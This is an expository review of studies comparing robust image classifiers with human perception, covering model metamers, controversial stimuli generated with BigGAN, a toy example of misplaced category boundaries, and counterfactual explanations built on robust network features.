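### Images that a network treats as equivalent

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for those changes. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. For example, the three-pixel classifier's logit is 0.2 for both the image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) and the image (0.40, 0, 0), which is mostly black.

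Feather and colleagues made each metamer by starting from noise and taking 24,000 gradient steps to match a photograph's activations at one layer of the network. Later layers depend only on the matched layer, so the network assigns both images to the same class. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories. If the network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people would recognise the metamers as easily as the photographs.

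For all ten ordinary networks in the main comparison, people recognised metamers from later layers less often, and for the latest layers their accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every version tested, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even for adversarially trained networks, metamers from late layers were harder to recognise than photographs.

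A control experiment by Feather and colleagues bears on whether smoothness explains why robust gradients look better. They generated metamers of an ordinary AlexNet while penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained network, so smoothing the image reproduces only part of the benefit.

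More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not significant, which is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. Clearer evidence comes from two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. The one designed to reduce aliasing (false patterns that appear when a network shrinks its internal maps) had much more recognisable metamers than the one whose first stage is modelled on the visual cortex.

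How well people recognised a network's metamers also correlated closely with how well other networks recognised them. Much of what an ordinary network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They used controversial stimuli, images made so that two models give conflicting answers. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) points out that people's answers to such an image must count as evidence against at least one of the models. In that earlier work, on digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with robust models over ordinary ones. Images on which two robust models disagreed were often unrecognisable, so they provided little evidence about the boundary between two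 real categories.

To get recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of changing pixels directly. They picked two classifiers and two classes, and looked for an image that each classifier confidently put in a different class, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other. The search generated 22 candidate images at a time, scored them by the two classifiers' probabilities, and moved towards the inputs that scored best. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

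The four classifiers were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L (a recent convolutional design) and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All had been adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and their robust accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so every image received ten judgements. The table shows how well different predictors matched individual choices:

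| Predictor | Agreement with individual choices |
|---|---|
| The two classifiers for which the image was made | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four classifiers, on images made for other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another person | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The 17 additional classifiers came from RobustBench and were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with one another on 67.2% of images, no more often than they agreed with people.

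Among the 17 robust classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not clearly agree better with people. The correlations of agreement with network size and with accuracy on clean and attacked images ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With 17 classifiers, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and their robust accuracies spanned only 39% to 61%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relation. It also included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether robust training brings a classifier closer to people.

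### Does the selection of images explain the result?

Reznik and colleagues chose the images because the classifiers disagree on them, and this selection could itself have lowered the classifiers' scores. To test this, they simulated participants for each of the four classifiers. The simulated participants' choices followed that classifier's preferences, with enough randomness to make them as consistent with one another as the real participants. Each classifier matched between 85.5% and 87.9% of the choices simulated from its own preferences on the images made to target it. So the method did not force any particular classifier down to 50%, and one that had captured people's preferences could have done well.

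Two classifiers give opposite answers to each image, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. The four classifiers' rates of agreement with people must therefore average about 50%, and they do. If all four were equally close to people, each would have a rate of 50%, no matter how close that was. For example, if two classifiers each matched people on 99% of all images but made their errors on different ones, each would still match people only half the time on the images where the two classifiers disagreed.

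The near-chance figures therefore show that none of the four classifiers is much more human-like than the others, but not how often any of them differs from people. The same applies to a further analysis, in which agreement stayed between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that all ten participants judged alike, because agreement would average about 50% on any subset of the images. However, the existence of images with unanimous human judgments does show that each classifier can be confident in a category that all ten people reject in favour of the alternative.

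The 17 additional classifiers give better evidence of a general difference between classifiers and people, because the search targeted neither them nor the participants. Their agreement with people was 14 percentage points lower than people's agreement with each other, a gap that is hard to attribute to ambiguous images. The gap may still be larger than on other generated images, since many of these classifiers share designs and training data with the four targeted ones and probably make some of the same errors. Collecting judgements on BigGAN images not optimised for disagreement would show how large the gap normally is.

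The reverse test is hard to run. Reznik and colleagues note that individuals may make errors peculiar to them, which a search aimed at one person's visual system might expose.

### Near natural images and far from them

A classifier can respond to the same changes as people near natural images and still put its category boundaries elsewhere. Suppose images have two features, natural images lie near (1, 0) for class A and (−1, 0) for class B, and people go only by the sign of the first feature. A classifier answers A when the logit x₁ − x₂³ is positive. At both natural images, the gradient of this logit is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction that matters to people. The classifier is also robust there to any change shorter than 0.5. The three kinds of experiment nevertheless give different results:

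| Test | Image | Logit | Classifier's answer | People's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | (1, 0) | 1.0 | A | A |
| Follow the gradient from it towards B | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | B | B |
| Find another image with the same logit | (−1, −1.26) | 1.0 | A | B |
| Search widely for disagreement | (1, 1.5) | −2.4 | B | A |

Following the gradient changes the classifier's answer and people's answer at the same point, because the path stays on the line where the two agree. The mismatch appears only when the second feature changes a lot, and not in the natural images or small perturbations of them.

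Adversarial training constrains the classifier's answers only within the training budget around each training image. If every value of a 224-by-224 colour image changes by 4/255, the L2 length of the change is about 6, while typical photographs are 130 apart. The training loss therefore doesn't directly constrain the classifier's answers in most of the space between photographs, as Reznik and colleagues also argue. Participants mostly agreed about the generated images, so people's categories extend into that space.

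The networks of Gaziv and colleagues had a training budget of 3, yet their gradients still led to images that people recognised at a distance of 30, which is more than the training guaranteed. This empirical finding covers only paths that followed the networks' own gradients. It doesn't imply that the networks would classify other images at that distance as people do.

The type of training may also explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Reznik and colleagues used only classifiers trained for L-infinity robustness, which had weaker effects on people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. Making controversial images for the L2-trained ResNet-50s would show how much the type of training matters.

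Searches that start from noise produce images even less like photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, searches on robust ImageNet classifiers with lower-dimensional class regions produced recognisable textures and parts of objects, while searches on non-robust ones produced what looked like white noise. Gaziv and colleagues' noise images may have done so well because the search continued after the classifier was confident and people had only nine answers to choose from.

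### Readable counterfactuals as explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that would receive a different answer. For a photograph classified as a cat, it might show what would have to change for the classifier to answer "dog". The usual way to find one is to minimise

distance from the original image + λ · loss for the desired class,

where λ sets how much the new answer matters. An adversarial attack solves essentially the same problem, so for an ordinary classifier the result may be an unchanged-looking cat with invisible noise. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites earlier evidence that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the classifier is more robust.

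In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use a robust network to make readable counterfactuals for ordinary classifiers. They encode the original image and a real image of the desired class as inputs to an image generator, and connect the two by a path of intermediate images. They adjust the path so that consecutive images differ as little as possible, as measured by the internal features of a robust ResNet-50. Finally, they move the end of the path closer to the original while the classifier still assigns the desired class.

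They compared this with a plain gradient search over the generator's inputs, on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. A lower FID means more realistic images, and a lower LPIPS means a smaller distance from the original. The last column gives the share of the change, measured in a robust network's features, that lies along the manifold of generated images:

| Method | Classifier explained | FID | LPIPS | Share along the manifold |
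|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | Ordinary | 25.4 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Plain gradient search | Robust | 13.2 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Path through robust features | Ordinary | 8.5 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Replacing the ordinary classifier with a robust one roughly halved both the FID and the distance from the original, which supports the idea that a robust classifier's own gradients lead to more meaningful changes. The path method gave the best images, but their quality is weaker evidence about the classifier they are meant to explain. The generator and the robust features keep the images realistic, and the method starts with a path that ends at a real image of the desired class. The ordinary classifier only has to assign the result to that class.

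Images of a cat gradually acquiring a dog's muzzle and ears may therefore show how a plausible dog differs from this cat, without showing which differences the classifier uses. They also hide the fact that invisible noise could change the classifier's prediction. Ross and Doshi-Velez made a similar objection to cleaned-up gradient maps. One could test the method on two classifiers, one of which has learned to tell cats from dogs by the background. If the counterfactuals looked the same for both, they would not explain the classifiers.

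Zaher and colleagues did not ask people to judge the images. For several of their measures, they instead assumed that distances in a robust network's features match human perception. They used a separate robust network for much of the evaluation, so the method could not score well there merely by exploiting the features it was optimised for. But two robust networks can share errors that people don't make, and the metamer experiments show that robust networks can respond the same way to images that look different to people.

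Counterfactuals made by following a robust classifier's own gradient are easier to interpret, because the classifier itself determines what changes. Results such as DiffROAR also suggest that its gradient ranks informative pixels higher than uninformative ones. But the features the gradient shows may not be the ones people would use. The gradient of Santurkar and colleagues' horse and zebra classifier was useful as an explanation because it revealed that the classifier differed from human judgement by relying on backgrounds. If the gradient had added stripes to the horse instead, it would have shown that the classifier uses stripes for images near that photograph, but not that it would label a striped horse or an unusual zebra as people would.
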